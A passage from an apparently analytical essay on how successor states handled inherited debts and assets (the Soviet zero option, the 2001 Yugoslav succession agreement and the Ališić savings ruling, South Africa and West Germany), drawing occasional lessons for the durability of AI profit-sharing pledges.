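Ukraine was the only republic that consistently rejected the zero option. It insisted on paying 16.37 percent of the debt and receiving the same share of the assets. In March 1993 the creditors agreed not to ask Ukraine for payment until it had reached a settlement with Russia, which allowed the Paris talks to go ahead.

In December 1994, heavily in debt to Russia for gas and loans, Ukraine dropped its resistance and agreed to let Russia take over its share of the Soviet Union's debts and assets. Prime Minister Vitaly Masol said Ukraine did not have the $800 million a year it needed to service its share of the debt, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, Ukraine Reach Zero Option Deal*. Russia also promised buildings for Ukrainian diplomats in 14 countries.

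Ukraine's parliament had to approve the agreement but never did. In February 1997 it postponed ratification until Russia supplied an inventory and valuation of Soviet property abroad, as well as figures for the gold reserves and the state diamond collection. Russia refused, according to Uvarov's *The heavy legacy of the Soviet regime*.

Without an inventory, it is hard to judge whether Ukraine was right to refuse. Its share of the debt was $15.8 billion. At 10 cents on the dollar, its share of the foreign claims was worth about $2.5 billion. The remaining assets would have had to be worth about $81 billion in total for Ukraine's share of them to cover the $13.3 billion difference.

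Some estimates are higher. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine, Russia at odds over Soviet-era assets* reports that Ukrainian officials cited unofficial Russian estimates of around $400 billion for Soviet property, which Russia had not confirmed. UNITED24 Media's *How Russia Stole Billions From Ukraine Over 30 Years Ago*, which argues Ukraine's side, quotes an estimate of $100 billion for the gold and diamonds alone. But the 240 tons of gold disclosed in 1991 were worth less than $3 billion. Even the much larger amount of gold estimated by the CIA would have been worth only about $26 billion at the same price, so the diamonds would have had to account for most of the $100 billion.

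Ukraine also sued in London in 2001 for the former Soviet trade mission there. The High Court rejected the claim the next year, but barred Russia from disposing of the building until the two states had settled their dispute. Denmark's Supreme Court rejected another Ukrainian claim in 2007 because the Danish government had recognized Russia as successor to Soviet property. Ukraine's protests stopped or delayed the transfer of titles to Russia in 13 countries, but the only building Ukraine received was its embassy in Warsaw, which it already occupied.

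After the full-scale Russian invasion in 2022, Ukraine planned to claim 18 more properties in Britain, worth £100 million. Vladimir Putin complains that Russia paid $16 billion of debt on Ukraine's behalf. Uvarov answers that Russia paid without Ukraine's consent, so the payment created no obligation. In practice, Ukraine avoided paying the debt without formally giving up its claim to the assets, but Russia has kept nearly all of them.

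### Paying off the debt

After more short postponements, Russia and the Paris Club agreed in April 1996 to reschedule $33 billion of debt, with up to 25 years to repay. The agreement mostly delayed repayment rather than reducing the debt, since Russia still owed the principal and paid interest on it. Japan, for example, had charged 5.3 percent on the yen loans it rescheduled in 1994.

Russia joined the Paris Club as a creditor in September 1997, hoping to collect more on loans the Soviet Union had made. Its settlement with France over the Tsar's bonds had removed the last obstacle to membership, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, France Agree on Tsarist Debt Settlement*.

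In August 1998 a financial crisis forced Russia to default on its domestic bonds. It kept paying the international bonds it had issued in its own name since 1996, but fell behind on the debts it had inherited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Paris Club Debt and U.S. Interests*, commercial banks then forgave a substantial part of their Soviet-era loans, while the Paris Club governments only suspended principal repayments until the end of 2000. In January 2001 the prime minister announced that Russia would pay the Paris Club only part of what was due. The creditors reacted so strongly that Putin reversed the decision and promised full payment.

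Rising oil prices then made the debt much easier to pay. Russia repaid $15 billion ahead of schedule in 2005. In August 2006 it cleared the rest of its Paris Club debt by repaying $11.1 billion and buying back another $10.2 billion at market price, which saved it interest.

Russia also owed smaller Soviet debts to other creditors, including Yugoslavia, which had itself broken up. It had to settle that debt with Yugoslavia's five successor states, and in 2017 it made the last payment on the Soviet Union's foreign debt, to Bosnia and Herzegovina.

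## Yugoslavia's breakup: dividing debts and assets among five states

When Yugoslavia broke up in 1991 and 1992, Serbia and Montenegro wanted to be recognized as its continuation, as Russia had been for the Soviet Union. On 27 April 1992 they formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and maintained that it was the same state as the old federation. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Macedonia (now North Macedonia) argued that the federation had dissolved and that all five states were its equal successors. The five took nine more years to agree on how to divide the federation's property and debts, and they still have not finished dividing them.

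### Belgrade's claim to be Yugoslavia

If the new Yugoslavia was the continuator state, it already owned the federation's gold, bank accounts and embassies abroad, and the other four states could only ask for a share. If the federation had dissolved, all five had a claim. In 2001 the five states listed about $1.02 billion of gold and bank balances abroad, apart from the reserves at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Belgrade ended up with a right to 38 percent of that sum, about $635 million less than it could have claimed as the continuator. But as the continuator, it would also have remained responsible for more of the debt.

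Serbia argued that the departing republics had seceded from a state that still existed. The European Community referred the question to a commission of constitutional judges led by Robert Badinter, the president of France's Constitutional Council. The commission replied in Opinion No. 1, on 29 November 1991, that Yugoslavia was "engaged in a process of dissolution". Pellet (1992), in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, thought this showed little originality, since the federation was visibly falling apart.

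The commission gave firmer answers in July 1992. Opinion No. 8 found that the dissolution was complete and that no state could claim to be the sole successor. Opinion No. 9 told the successors to settle the division by agreement and aim for an equitable result. Opinion No. 10 treated the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia as a new state.

In September the UN Security Council and General Assembly decided that Belgrade could not automatically continue Yugoslavia's membership and had to apply for its own. In December the IMF found that Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and named all five states as successors to its assets and liabilities in the Fund, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yugoslavia Loses IMF Membership* (1993).

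Russia had faced no such resistance. It had about half of the Soviet Union's people and three-quarters of its land, while Serbia and Montenegro had well under half of Yugoslavia's people and land. But it probably mattered more that most of the other Soviet republics had supported Russia, whereas the other Yugoslav republics opposed Belgrade's claim, and two of them were at war with forces it supported.

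Belgrade kept up the claim for eight years. UN sanctions froze much of the federation's money abroad, but Belgrade still held most of the federal property within its reach. Slovenia's parliament complained in 1994 that Belgrade was using the federation's financial assets to pay for the war. After Slobodan Milošević fell in October 2000, the new government applied within weeks to join the UN as a new state. The change of government made a settlement possible, and the five states signed their agreement eight months later.

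### Debts that had an address and debts that did not

The successors and their creditors divided Yugoslavia's foreign debt into allocated and unallocated debt. The *Agreement on Succession Issues* (2001), the treaty that the five states eventually signed, defines allocated debt as debt whose final beneficiary is in a particular successor state or group of states. Slovenia, for example, had to accept the debt from a loan for a Slovenian power station, whatever its share of the unallocated debt, because the treaty did not treat allocated debt as a matter of succession. Unallocated debt had financed the federation as a whole or had beneficiaries that nobody could trace.

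For unallocated debt, the states and their creditors needed a formula, and the IMF had supplied one. To divide Yugoslavia's position in the Fund, it had given each state a percentage that broadly reflected its economic weight:

- Serbia and Montenegro: 36.52 percent
- Croatia: 28.49 percent
- Slovenia: 16.39 percent
- Bosnia and Herzegovina: 13.20 percent
- Macedonia: 5.40 percent

Suppose Yugoslavia owed 100, of which 60 was allocated and 40 was not. If 10 of the allocated debt had gone to Slovenian projects, Slovenia would owe that 10 plus 16.39 percent of 40, or 16.6. If 8 had gone to Macedonian projects, Macedonia would owe 10.2, almost twice what it would owe if the formula applied to the whole debt. A republic that had borrowed heavily for its own projects therefore could not pass the cost to the others. The Soviet republics, by contrast, had applied one set of percentages to the whole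 debt, regardless of where the money had gone.

### Separate deals with foreign creditors

The Paris Club's creditor governments settled with Slovenia and Croatia in the first half of the 1990s, before the five states had agreed with each other. Each of the two accepted the debt allocated to it and its IMF percentage of the unallocated debt.

The commercial banks, which negotiated together as the London Club, had a stronger position because a 1988 refinancing agreement had made borrowers in all the republics jointly and severally liable for the whole debt. This put Slovenia, the richest republic, at the greatest risk.

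Slovenia agreed to take on 18 percent of the debt under the 1988 agreement, and Croatia 29.5 percent. In 1996 both issued new bonds to the banks for these amounts, and the banks released them from liability for the rest. For every $1 billion of debt, Slovenia accepted about $16 million more than the IMF percentages implied, and Croatia about $10 million more. That was a modest price for escaping a possible claim to the whole sum, and the deal also let both countries borrow abroad in their own names. The banks gained solvent debtors for nearly half of the money while sanctions still limited what they could collect from Belgrade.

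Bosnia and Macedonia also reached agreements, leaving only Belgrade without one. In the 2001 treaty, Belgrade accepted its own allocated debt and its share of the rest. The treaty also protected the other four states from further claims by Belgrade, whatever terms it obtained from its creditors. The Paris Club agreed in November 2001 to cancel, in stages, about two-thirds of what Belgrade owed it, and the commercial banks wrote off 62 percent in 2004. Slovenia and Croatia had received no comparable reduction, but settling earlier had given them access to credit that Belgrade lacked for most of the 1990s.

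### The 2001 agreement

The five states signed the treaty in Vienna on 29 June 2001, after five years of mediation by Sir Arthur Watts, a British lawyer. It took effect on 2 June 2004, thirty days after Croatia became the last of them to ratify it. It has seven annexes:

| Annex | Subject | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | State property inside Yugoslavia | Goes to the state where it is located, without compensation |
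| B | Embassies and consulates | The states divide the buildings by fixed shares of their value |
| C | Financial assets and debts | Fixed shares for assets abroad; earlier deals on debts are final |
| D | Archives | Each state gets the records that concern its territory; the states agree on the rest or hold it in common |
| E | Pensions | Each state pays the pensions it funded as a republic, and federal pensions owed to its citizens |
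| F | Other rights and liabilities | The states share what the other annexes leave out |
| G | Private property | Each state protects the rights of people and companies from the others |

Under Annex A, the states did not have to value every barracks and ministry, but the arrangement favoured Serbia because most federal institutions were in Belgrade. A state that considered the result significantly unequal could complain to a joint committee, which could act only if all five members agreed.

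The five states argued more over their percentages of the assets. Central Banking's *Failure to reach agreement over ex-Yugo gold* reports that the central banks disagreed over whether to use the IMF formula or a European Central Bank model that gives more weight to population. Croatia and Slovenia would have received larger shares under the IMF formula, and the other three under the European model. Bosnia proposed combining the two.

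In April 2001 the states agreed to use the IMF percentages for the gold, reserves and shares held at the BIS, but without setting a precedent for anything else. They then negotiated different percentages for other assets:

| State | Assets at the BIS (percent) | Other financial assets abroad (percent) | Embassies and consulates (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 36.52 | 38.0 | 39.5 |
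| Croatia | 28.49 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Slovenia | 16.39 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Macedonia | 5.40 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Croatia gave up the most in the change from the IMF formula, which reduced its share of the $1.02 billion of other financial assets by about $56 million. Bosnia gained about $24 million and Macedonia about $21 million. Croatia had taken 28.49 percent of the unallocated Paris Club debt but received only 23 percent of these assets. The states bargained over each kind of property separately, and no single idea of an "equitable proportion" explains all three columns.

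The five states began dividing Yugoslavia's embassies by choosing one building each. Slovenia chose the embassy in Washington, Bosnia chose the one in London, and the other three each took a building in Paris.

Yugoslavia had run a federal fund through which the republics financed development in the poorer republics and Kosovo. One clause of the treaty's Annex C, which bears directly on AI sharing pledges, cancelled all obligations to and from the fund. Republics did not have to pay overdue contributions or repay what they had borrowed, and they could not recover what they had contributed. Foreign lenders still had claims after the federation dissolved, but its main promise to share wealth among its members lapsed. The poorer republics received slightly larger shares of the gold and embassies, which may have been partial compensation, although the treaty does not link the two.

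### What the five states have not divided

According to the Slovenian government's statement *25th anniversary of the signing of the Agreement on Succession Issues* (GOV.SI, 2026), Slovenia has so far received 13 properties abroad, about 220 million (presumably euros) in financial assets, 103 original treaties and 231 works of art. It still wants archives and cultural objects from the other states, as well as the rest of the embassies and financial assets. The successors have not settled who owns Yugoslavia's pavilion at the Venice Biennale.

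The largest gap in the division is financial. By 2012 the states had divided about $458 million of foreign currency held in American and other foreign banks, but GOV.SI lists the central bank's deposits at six joint-venture banks abroad as unresolved. In 2001 the states valued deposits at such banks at $645.55 million, more than 60 percent of the $1.02 billion on their list. The states also have not settled old trade balances with ten countries or Yugoslavia's debts to international organizations, including the UN.

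The treaty provides only weak ways to resolve these disputes. Its Standing Joint Committee can make recommendations but cannot impose a decision. It held its fifth meeting in November 2019, four years after the fourth, according to GOV.SI's *Senior representatives for succession issues meet in Zagreb* (2019). An outside expert can give binding interpretations of the treaty's terms but cannot decide how the states must apply them.

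Private owners have also had trouble, despite Annex G. Serbian courts have rejected claims by Slovenian companies on the grounds that Slovenia does not treat Serbian companies equally, even though the Serbian government accepts that it does. Bosnian owners want back hotels, holiday resorts and petrol stations in Croatia that Klix.ba's *Dosje s milijardama eura vrijednom imovinom BiH u Hrvatskoj* (2026) values at billions of euros. Only one Bosnian organization had recovered property by July 2026, according to Šarenkapa's *Samo jedan pravni subjekt iz BiH uspio je vratiti oduzetu imovinu* (2026).

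### The frozen savings

The treaty also failed to settle who owed money to ordinary savers. Yugoslavia needed hard currency, so its banks offered interest, often above 10 percent a year, on state-guaranteed deposits in German marks and other foreign currencies. Many of the savers worked abroad. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ališić and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2014) describes what the banks did with the money.

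From the 1970s the commercial banks passed almost all of their foreign-currency deposits to the National Bank of Yugoslavia, which took over the risk that the dinar would fall. By June 1988 the National Bank owed them about $9 billion, but only $1.4 billion had reached its accounts abroad, and the rest existed as bookkeeping entries. When savers rushed to withdraw their money in 1990, the government restricted withdrawals, and after the breakup the successor states froze most of what was left.

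Savers who had used a bank from another republic had the worst problem. Ljubljanska Banka, based in Slovenia's capital, had branches in Sarajevo, Zagreb and Skopje. At the end of 1991, its Sarajevo branch owed savers around 250 million marks and had less than 350,000 marks in its vault.

Slovenia argued that each state should guarantee the savings deposited on its territory. It had itself repaid people who had saved at Slovenian branches of Serbian and other banks, and the five states had divided the guarantees for post office savings in the same way. The Sarajevo branch had also received dinar loans in exchange for its foreign currency and had lent the money cheaply to local companies.

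Bosnia and Croatia replied that a bank must repay its depositors, wherever its branches are. Between 1984 and 1991, the Sarajevo bank had sent 245 million marks to Ljubljana and received only 41 million back. Slovenia said the rest had gone on to the National Bank of Yugoslavia, but there was no proof that the money had left Ljubljana where the banks had only made an accounting entry.

Macedonia repaid the savers in Skopje in full. Croatia let its citizens move their savings from the Zagreb branch to Croatian banks, and about two-thirds of the branch's clients did so. Both governments continued to demand the money from Slovenia. Bosnia refused to cover the branches of foreign banks, so savers in Sarajevo had a claim only on Ljubljanska Banka itself.

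Slovenia nationalized Ljubljanska Banka and in 1994 moved most of its assets to a new bank, Nova Ljubljanska Banka. The old bank kept the debts to savers in the other republics. From 1997, Slovenian law suspended the savers' lawsuits until the successor states reached an agreement. The 2001 treaty required the states to negotiate "without delay" with the help of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), but the BIS expert gave up in September 2002 after four rounds of talks. Slovenia's Constitutional Court struck down the suspension in 2009. Savers then won judgments against the old bank, but Slovenia could not show that any of them had been paid.

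### The Ališić ruling

In 2005 three Bosnian-born savers living in Germany sued all five states at the European Court of Human Rights. Emina Ališić had saved 4,715 marks and Aziz Sadžak 129,874 marks at Ljubljanska Banka in Sarajevo. Sakib Šahdanović had about 64,000 marks at the Tuzla branch of Investbanka, a Serbian bank.

Slovenia and Serbia argued that international law required them only to negotiate the succession in good faith, with no deadline. On 16 July 2014 the court rejected this argument. It noted that if successor states fail to agree, they must divide state debts equitably. It declined to divide the debts itself because it would have had to assess everything the five states had already received. But it held that unfinished negotiations did not justify making savers wait more than twenty years, especially since Croatia and Macedonia had shown that a state could pay savers first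 and negotiate with the other successor states afterwards.

A state is not normally liable for the debts of a company it owns. But Slovenia had removed most of Ljubljanska Banka's assets, and Serbia had made Investbanka write off large claims on other state-owned and socially owned companies. The court therefore held each state responsible for its bank's debts to the three savers.

A state that takes over an AI company could try the same manoeuvre, moving the models and data centres to a new company and leaving a sharing pledge with the old one. The savers defeated it because they had definite claims, usually recorded in a bankbook, and could go to an international court that both governments had agreed to obey. An AI pledge might not fall under any such court.

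### What the savers received

The court gave Slovenia and Serbia one year to arrange repayment for everyone in the same position, on the terms they had given savers at home. More than 8,000 people already had similar cases pending. Slovenia complained that the ruling placed a disproportionate burden on it, but passed a repayment law in June 2015. Serbia passed its own at the end of 2016.

Slovenia's first payments, totaling €685,000, went to 39 Croatian savers, according to The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia starts repaying savers of defunct LB bank*. The Sarajevo savers had to wait until Bosnia handed over the branch's records in October 2016. GOV.SI's *Implementation of the Ališić case* reports that by October 2018 Slovenia had made more than 32,370 payments, worth €289.7 million. The Council of Europe, which supervises compliance with the court's rulings, closed its review of Slovenia in March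 2018.

Slovenia had expected to pay €385 million to 230,000 savers. About 38,500 claims arrived by the deadline, a sixth of the expected number, but they accounted for three-quarters of the expected money. Most of those who did not apply had probably held small sums, and some must have died or lost touch with the bank.

Savers who did apply recovered more than they had deposited, but the gain was small for a 25-year wait. The average claim was for about €5,700 of principal, and the average payment was about €8,950. If the successful claims were typical in size, these savers earned less than 2 percent a year.

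The foreign banks settled with Slovenia and Croatia about twenty years before the Sarajevo savers were paid, because the banks could threaten both countries' access to credit. But they later lost 62 percent of Belgrade's share of the debt, while the savers who qualified for Slovenia's scheme got all their principal back.

Some savers did not qualify for repayment by Slovenia. Vladimir Landika deposited money in Sarajevo in 1981. In 1998 Bosnian authorities automatically moved his savings into a special account, without his consent, and converted them into certificates for buying state property. His heirs asked Slovenia to repay the original deposit. PILA's *ECtHR Finds Slovenia Not Liable for Savings Transferred to Bosnian Privatisation Accounts* (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them because Bosnia had made the transfer under its own law and without the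 Ljubljana bank's involvement.

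## South Africa and West Germany: paying the old regime's debts

South Africa's first democratic government, elected in April 1994, took on the debts of the apartheid regime that had jailed many of its members. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, accepted the German Reich's pre-war foreign debts in 1951, after years of Nazi default. Neither government had any sympathy for its predecessor, and either could have tried to disown at least some of the debt. They are usually said to have accepted the debts because they wanted to borrow again.

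### What South Africa owed in 1994

South Africa's foreign debt had been under a standstill since September 1985, when the government suspended repayments. Earlier that year, Chase Manhattan, an American bank, had refused to renew its loans, alarmed by growing violence and the government's refusal to consider political change. Rustomjee (2004) explains in *South Africa's Pathway Through Financial Crisis* that private borrowers had too much short-term debt, although the country had not borrowed too much overall.

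The regime then negotiated with the banks as a group. In October 1989 it agreed with 330 of them to repay about $1.5 billion of $20 billion in short-term debt over three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*. The deal disappointed anti-apartheid campaigners, who had hoped the debt would force political reform. A 1993 agreement covered the remaining debt, about $5 billion, so the banks had agreed repayment terms before the new government took office.

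Probe International (1997) puts South Africa's inherited foreign debt at about $18 billion. The public sector owed only about half of the country's foreign debt, and private borrowers owed the rest. Foreign debt fell from 12 percent of the central government's total debt in 1985 to 2.1 percent by June 1994, because few foreigners had been willing to lend.

The central bank's larger problem was its promises to supply dollars at fixed prices in the future, which it had made to attract foreign currency. It lost money on them whenever the rand fell. In 1994 these promises exceeded its reserves by $16 billion, so each further rise of 0.10 rand in the price of a dollar would have cost it about 1.6 billion rand.

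### Why the new government paid

In the early 1990s, leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's party, warned foreign banks that a future government might not repay new loans to the current government or South African businesses. They wanted the banks to stop making such loans. The warning did not cover existing loans, and it was similar to the advance warning that Kremer and Jayachandran later proposed for odious regimes.

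After the ANC took office, Mandela reappointed the central bank's governor, stressing the need for continuity in experience and policy, and kept the old government's finance minister. Ten years later another governor, Tito Mboweni, a former ANC minister, blamed apartheid for the central bank's promises to supply dollars, saying the old government could not have borrowed abroad any other way. But he said this while announcing that the bank had finally closed out the position rather than disowned it.

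These statements do not explain the decision in much detail, and the ANC's main economic policy documents barely discussed foreign borrowing. Campaigners offered a fuller explanation. Probe International's *Apartheid South Africa as a case study for cancellation of illegitimate debt* (2003) argues that the government depended on foreign investment, was afraid of "upsetting the markets", and did not want to jeopardize its new standing at the IMF and World Bank. This is the critics' account, but it fits what the government did.

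South Africa's new government had little to gain by refusing to pay. Repudiating the central government's foreign debt would have removed about 2 percent of what it owed. To save much more, it would have had to repudiate domestic debt and impose the losses on South African banks and savers.

### Cheap credit that South Africa hardly used

Within six months of the election, the rating agency Moody's gave South Africa an investment-grade rating. In December 1994 the government sold $750 million of bonds abroad at an interest rate 1.93 percentage points above that on US government debt. The extra interest came to about $14.5 million a year.

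It is hard to say how much of this success came from honouring the old debts. Financial sanctions were ending, and the government planned a smaller budget deficit than investors had expected, cut tariffs and promised the central bank independence. Lenders might have welcomed these policies even if the government had disputed some of the apartheid loans.

The government also wanted very little foreign credit. In its first budget, it planned to raise only 4.9 percent of its borrowing abroad, and it took no IMF loans in the decade after 1994. Rustomjee, who advised the deputy finance minister in the mid-1990s, attributes this caution largely to memories of the 1985 crisis. A foreign bond was useful mainly because lenders could use its price as a benchmark for state-owned companies, which could then borrow abroad themselves. The country's creditworthiness therefore mattered more to the wider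 economy than one would infer from the government's own borrowing.

### The campaign against apartheid debt

Campaigners had a strong case for calling the apartheid debt odious. Amnesty International's *Balancing Acts* (2024) says the regime borrowed to cope with sanctions and to sustain apartheid. Njongonkulu Ndungane, the Anglican archbishop of Cape Town, called for the debt to be declared odious and written off. The South African branch of Jubilee 2000, a campaign for debt cancellation, put the 1993 total at 86.7 billion rand, according to Probe International's *Unforgivable* (1999).

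Most campaigners did not want South Africa simply to stop paying. Green Left's *South Africa* urged the government to negotiate cancellation with its creditors, on the grounds that this would in effect be reparations from foreign banks and governments that had profited from apartheid. Jubilee also asked creditors to cancel the debt voluntarily, but threatened to call for repudiation if they refused.

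Walker (2002) objected that most of the government's debt by then was domestic and dated from after apartheid. Much of it was in tradable bonds, so refusing to pay could have hurt people who had never lent to the old regime. Business leaders worried about the country's credit record. Jim Buys, an economist at Business South Africa, accepted that the debt was odious but thought repudiation was "not even worth contemplating".

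*Saddled with apartheid debts* (Probe International, 1997) reports that South Africa, which had ruled Namibia until 1990, cancelled debts that Namibia owed it, calling them odious. The government therefore accepted the moral argument against such debts when it was the lender, which suggests that it paid its own creditors for practical reasons.

### Why Bonn accepted the Reich's debts

German governments, states and cities borrowed heavily abroad in the 1920s. Two of the best-known loans, the Dawes and Young, helped Germany finance its reparations for the First World War. The Nazis first paid part of the interest in scrip worth half its face value, then defaulted on both loans in 1934. They resumed payments to British bondholders after Britain threatened retaliation. The scrip payments and defaults lowered the price of German debt, and the Nazis secretly bought some of it back at the lower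 prices. Guinnane (2004), in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung*, cites an estimate that German buyers had repurchased 32 percent of the country's foreign debt by January 1937.

West Germany was still under American, British and French occupation when Adenauer took office in 1949. John McCloy, the American high commissioner, told the Germans that year to expect no new private credit until they had dealt with the old debts. Allied officials also made a debt settlement a condition for ending the occupation.

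In a letter of 6 March 1951, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Allied High Commission for Germany* (1951), Adenauer confirmed that West Germany was liable for the Reich's pre-war foreign debt. The same day, the Allies announced a revision of the occupation rules. They had prepared the documents the previous autumn, but the US State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that they could not issue them until the two sides had agreed on the wording of Adenauer's assurance.

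Adenauer also accepted the debts of Prussia, a state the Allies had abolished, but he asked the creditors to take account of West Germany's losses of territory and wealth. *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2019) quotes his view that the world would not trust the German economy again without visible proof that Germany took its old obligations seriously.

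### The London Debt Agreement

The negotiations in London lasted for most of 1952. Hermann Abs, who led the German delegation, had been a manager of Deutsche Bank under the Nazis. He argued that West Germany could pay only what it earned from exports. If the creditors accepted this limit, paying one of them more would leave less for the others, so they had to compete with each other instead of jointly demanding more from Germany.

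The United States made the largest concession. According to Guinnane's 2015 article for VoxEU, it offered to reduce its claim for post-war aid from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion if Germany reached a satisfactory settlement of its pre-war debts. This left more money for private bondholders. US Senator Guy Gillette complained that American taxpayers were giving up their claims so that private creditors could collect.

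The *Agreement on German External Debts* (1953), usually called the London Debt Agreement, lists 20 creditor governments, including Iran, Yugoslavia and apartheid South Africa. West Germany's parliament first rejected it, partly because members resented the French occupation, then approved it in a second vote under heavy American pressure. The table uses Guinnane's figures, which cover public and private debts.

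| Type of debt | Before (billions of marks) | After (billions of marks) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-war debts | 13.5 | 7.5 | 44% |
| Post-war aid | 16.2 | 7.0 | 57% |
| Total | 29.7 | 14.5 | 51% |

The pre-war creditors lost more than the table shows, because it leaves out most of Germany's unpaid interest. Simple interest of 3 percent a year on 13.5 billion marks from 1934 to 1953 would have come to about 7.7 billion. Adding this brings the claim to 21.2 billion marks and the reduction to about 65 percent.

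Part of the reduction came from ignoring the gold clauses in many of the loans. These clauses required Germany to repay dollars at their original value in gold, which was higher because the United States had devalued the dollar in 1933. Without the clauses, each dollar of debt cost Germany 4.20 marks instead of 7.11, a saving of 41 percent.

West Germany paid only interest for the first five years. In 1953 the interest came to 567 million marks, less than the country's trade surplus of 708 million. From 1958 the annual payments rose to 765 million marks, but by 1968 the trade surplus had reached 18.4 billion, and the debt had become a minor expense. West Germany made the last regular payment in 1983, on schedule.

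The agreement postponed claims from countries that Germany had fought or occupied in the Second World War until a final settlement of reparations. Investors who had bought German bonds in the 1920s therefore had a timetable for repayment, while many of the Reich's victims did not. Adenauer separately agreed to pay $1 billion to Israel and $500 million to a body representing Jewish victims. The size of this commitment, which Abs opposed, undermined his argument in London that Germany could not afford to pay more.

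### Interest that waited for reunification

West Germany argued that it should not have to pay all of a debt that a larger country had incurred. The creditors agreed to postpone some of the unpaid interest on the Dawes, Young and other pre-war loans until Germany reunified. Bondholders received certificates that would entitle them to new bonds if that happened.

The negotiators had avoided issuing ordinary bonds because they did not want a market price that showed how likely investors thought reunification was. Investors traded the certificates anyway, at about 8 percent of face value in the early 1970s. The German debt office bought many of them. The original claims were worth about 1 billion marks, but after reunification in 1990 Germany had to issue only 240 million marks of new bonds. It paid the last instalment on 3 October 2010, the twentieth anniversary of reunification, according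 to The Moscow Times' *Germany Settles Outstanding WWI Debt* (2010).

An AI sharing pledge would also depend on an event that might never happen. The German promise worked partly because West Germany was never going to refuse reunification to save a few hundred million marks. A company that had promised to share profits above a certain level might well move profits elsewhere to stay below it. The German promise was also easy to keep because the payments were tiny compared with the cost of reunification, whereas payments under an AI pledge would be enormous if profits reached the levels the pledges were written for.

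### What lenders learn from a new government

The political scientist Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, argues that lenders judge a government's conduct in light of its circumstances. They learn little from a default during a severe slump, when even a reliable government might not pay, and more from one in good times. When a new government with different aims takes over, its predecessor's record becomes a weaker guide. Lenders revise their opinion of a government most when it does something unexpected.

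Suppose lenders see an even chance that a new government is reliable. A reliable government always pays, and an unreliable one pays half the time. After one payment, the chance that the government is reliable rises to 67 percent, and after two it rises to 80 percent. The risk that it will miss the next payment falls from 25 percent at the start to 10 percent after two payments. If it misses one, lenders know that it is unreliable. When the government changes again, lenders have to learn whether the new one is reliable. Amador and Phelan (2018) model a similar process in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, in which a government can switch between a type that never defaults and one that defaults when it benefits from doing so, and lenders cannot see which type is in power.

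On this theory, Adenauer's treatment of the Nazis' unpaid debts was the first good evidence of whether he would default. The Nazis' own defaults did not prove that he would. The ANC had an even better chance to surprise lenders by paying, because its leaders had threatened default.

Odette Lienau (2014), in *It's time we reconsidered the principle that states must always repay their sovereign debt*, argues that markets have not always required a new regime to pay the old one's debts. After the First World War, she argues, some American banks wanted to lend to Soviet Russia even though it had repudiated its predecessor's debts, because they were competing with established European lenders. The stricter rule developed after 1945. The World Bank insisted on repayment, and from the 1970s commercial banks lent in large groups, which made it harder for one bank to act differently from the rest.

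Lienau also thinks that lenders can distinguish a principled refusal from an unwillingness to pay. New Books Network's *Rethinking Sovereign Debt* describes her case for recognizing "principled default". For example, a new government might owe 100, including 20 that paid for political prisons. If it refuses to pay the 20 but pays the other 80 on time, it gives lenders evidence that it will repay ordinary loans. A government that only wanted to save money would have defaulted on more of the debt. But a government can invent a principle to suit its budget, as the southern US states did after Reconstruction.

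Tomz and Lienau disagree less than they appear to. If lenders consider why a government defaults, as Tomz argues, they could in principle excuse a refusal to repay apartheid-era debt. South Africa and West Germany both accepted their predecessors' debts, so their later access to credit cannot show how lenders would have responded to a selective refusal.

Adenauer's statements and South Africa's quick return to the bond market support the reputation theory, but Lienau's account better explains how creditors behaved as a group. South Africa's creditor banks negotiated together, and McCloy's warning about credit came from an occupying government, not from lenders who had each judged the risk themselves. Chase's decision in 1985 also supports her view that lenders take politics into account, although political unrest was also a financial risk.

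West Germany also shows that a government can regain its credit without paying in full. It acknowledged the debts first and then negotiated a reduction of more than half.

Security probably mattered as much as credit in the German case. The United States wanted a prosperous ally against the Soviet Union, and the $2 billion it gave up was about 4 percent of its defence spending in 1953. West Germany needed American protection and wanted its sovereignty back. South Africa had no such patron, but it had domestic bondholders and a negotiated transition in which members of the old government stayed in the cabinet.

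A new government would have similar reasons to keep an AI sharing pledge if the beneficiaries included its own voters or an ally it depended on. People in poor countries with neither votes nor influence would have to rely much more on the government's concern for its reputation.

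## How often promises are broken after a change of regime

The cases in the earlier sections cannot show how often new governments break old promises, because most of those cases are famous for the disputes that followed. Anyone who holds a long-term promise from a state needs to know how likely a new regime is to break it. To estimate that, researchers have to count every change of regime, including the many after which the new rulers kept paying.

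Famous cases show the share of breaches that followed a change of regime, which is different from the share of regime changes that led to a breach. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) can be used to compare the two. There were more than 300 regimes in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985, and Kennedy identified 28 "mass expropriators", which took foreign companies in every major sector of the economy. Nineteen of the 28 had come to power through coups, revolutions or violent independence struggles. Kennedy does not say how many of the other regimes had done so. The table is an illustration based on the assumptions that there were exactly 300 regimes and that half took power by force.

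| How the regime came to power | Mass expropriation | No mass expropriation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By force | 19 | 131 | 150 |
| Peacefully | 9 | 141 | 150 |
| Total | 28 | 272 | 300 |

Of the 28 mass expropriators, 19 (68 percent) had come to power by force, but only 13 percent of all regimes that came to power by force became mass expropriators. The 13 percent is based on an assumed total of 150 such regimes; if there were only 75, it would be 25 percent. Among all regimes, about 9 percent became mass expropriators, a figure that doesn't depend on how many took power by force.

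### Counting expropriations

Most research on expropriation since 1960 builds on a count by Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, that covers 1960 to 1979. Kobrin counts expropriation acts, defining an act as the forced divestment of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Seizing a hundred tea estates in a year would therefore add one to the count, as would seizing a single giant copper company.

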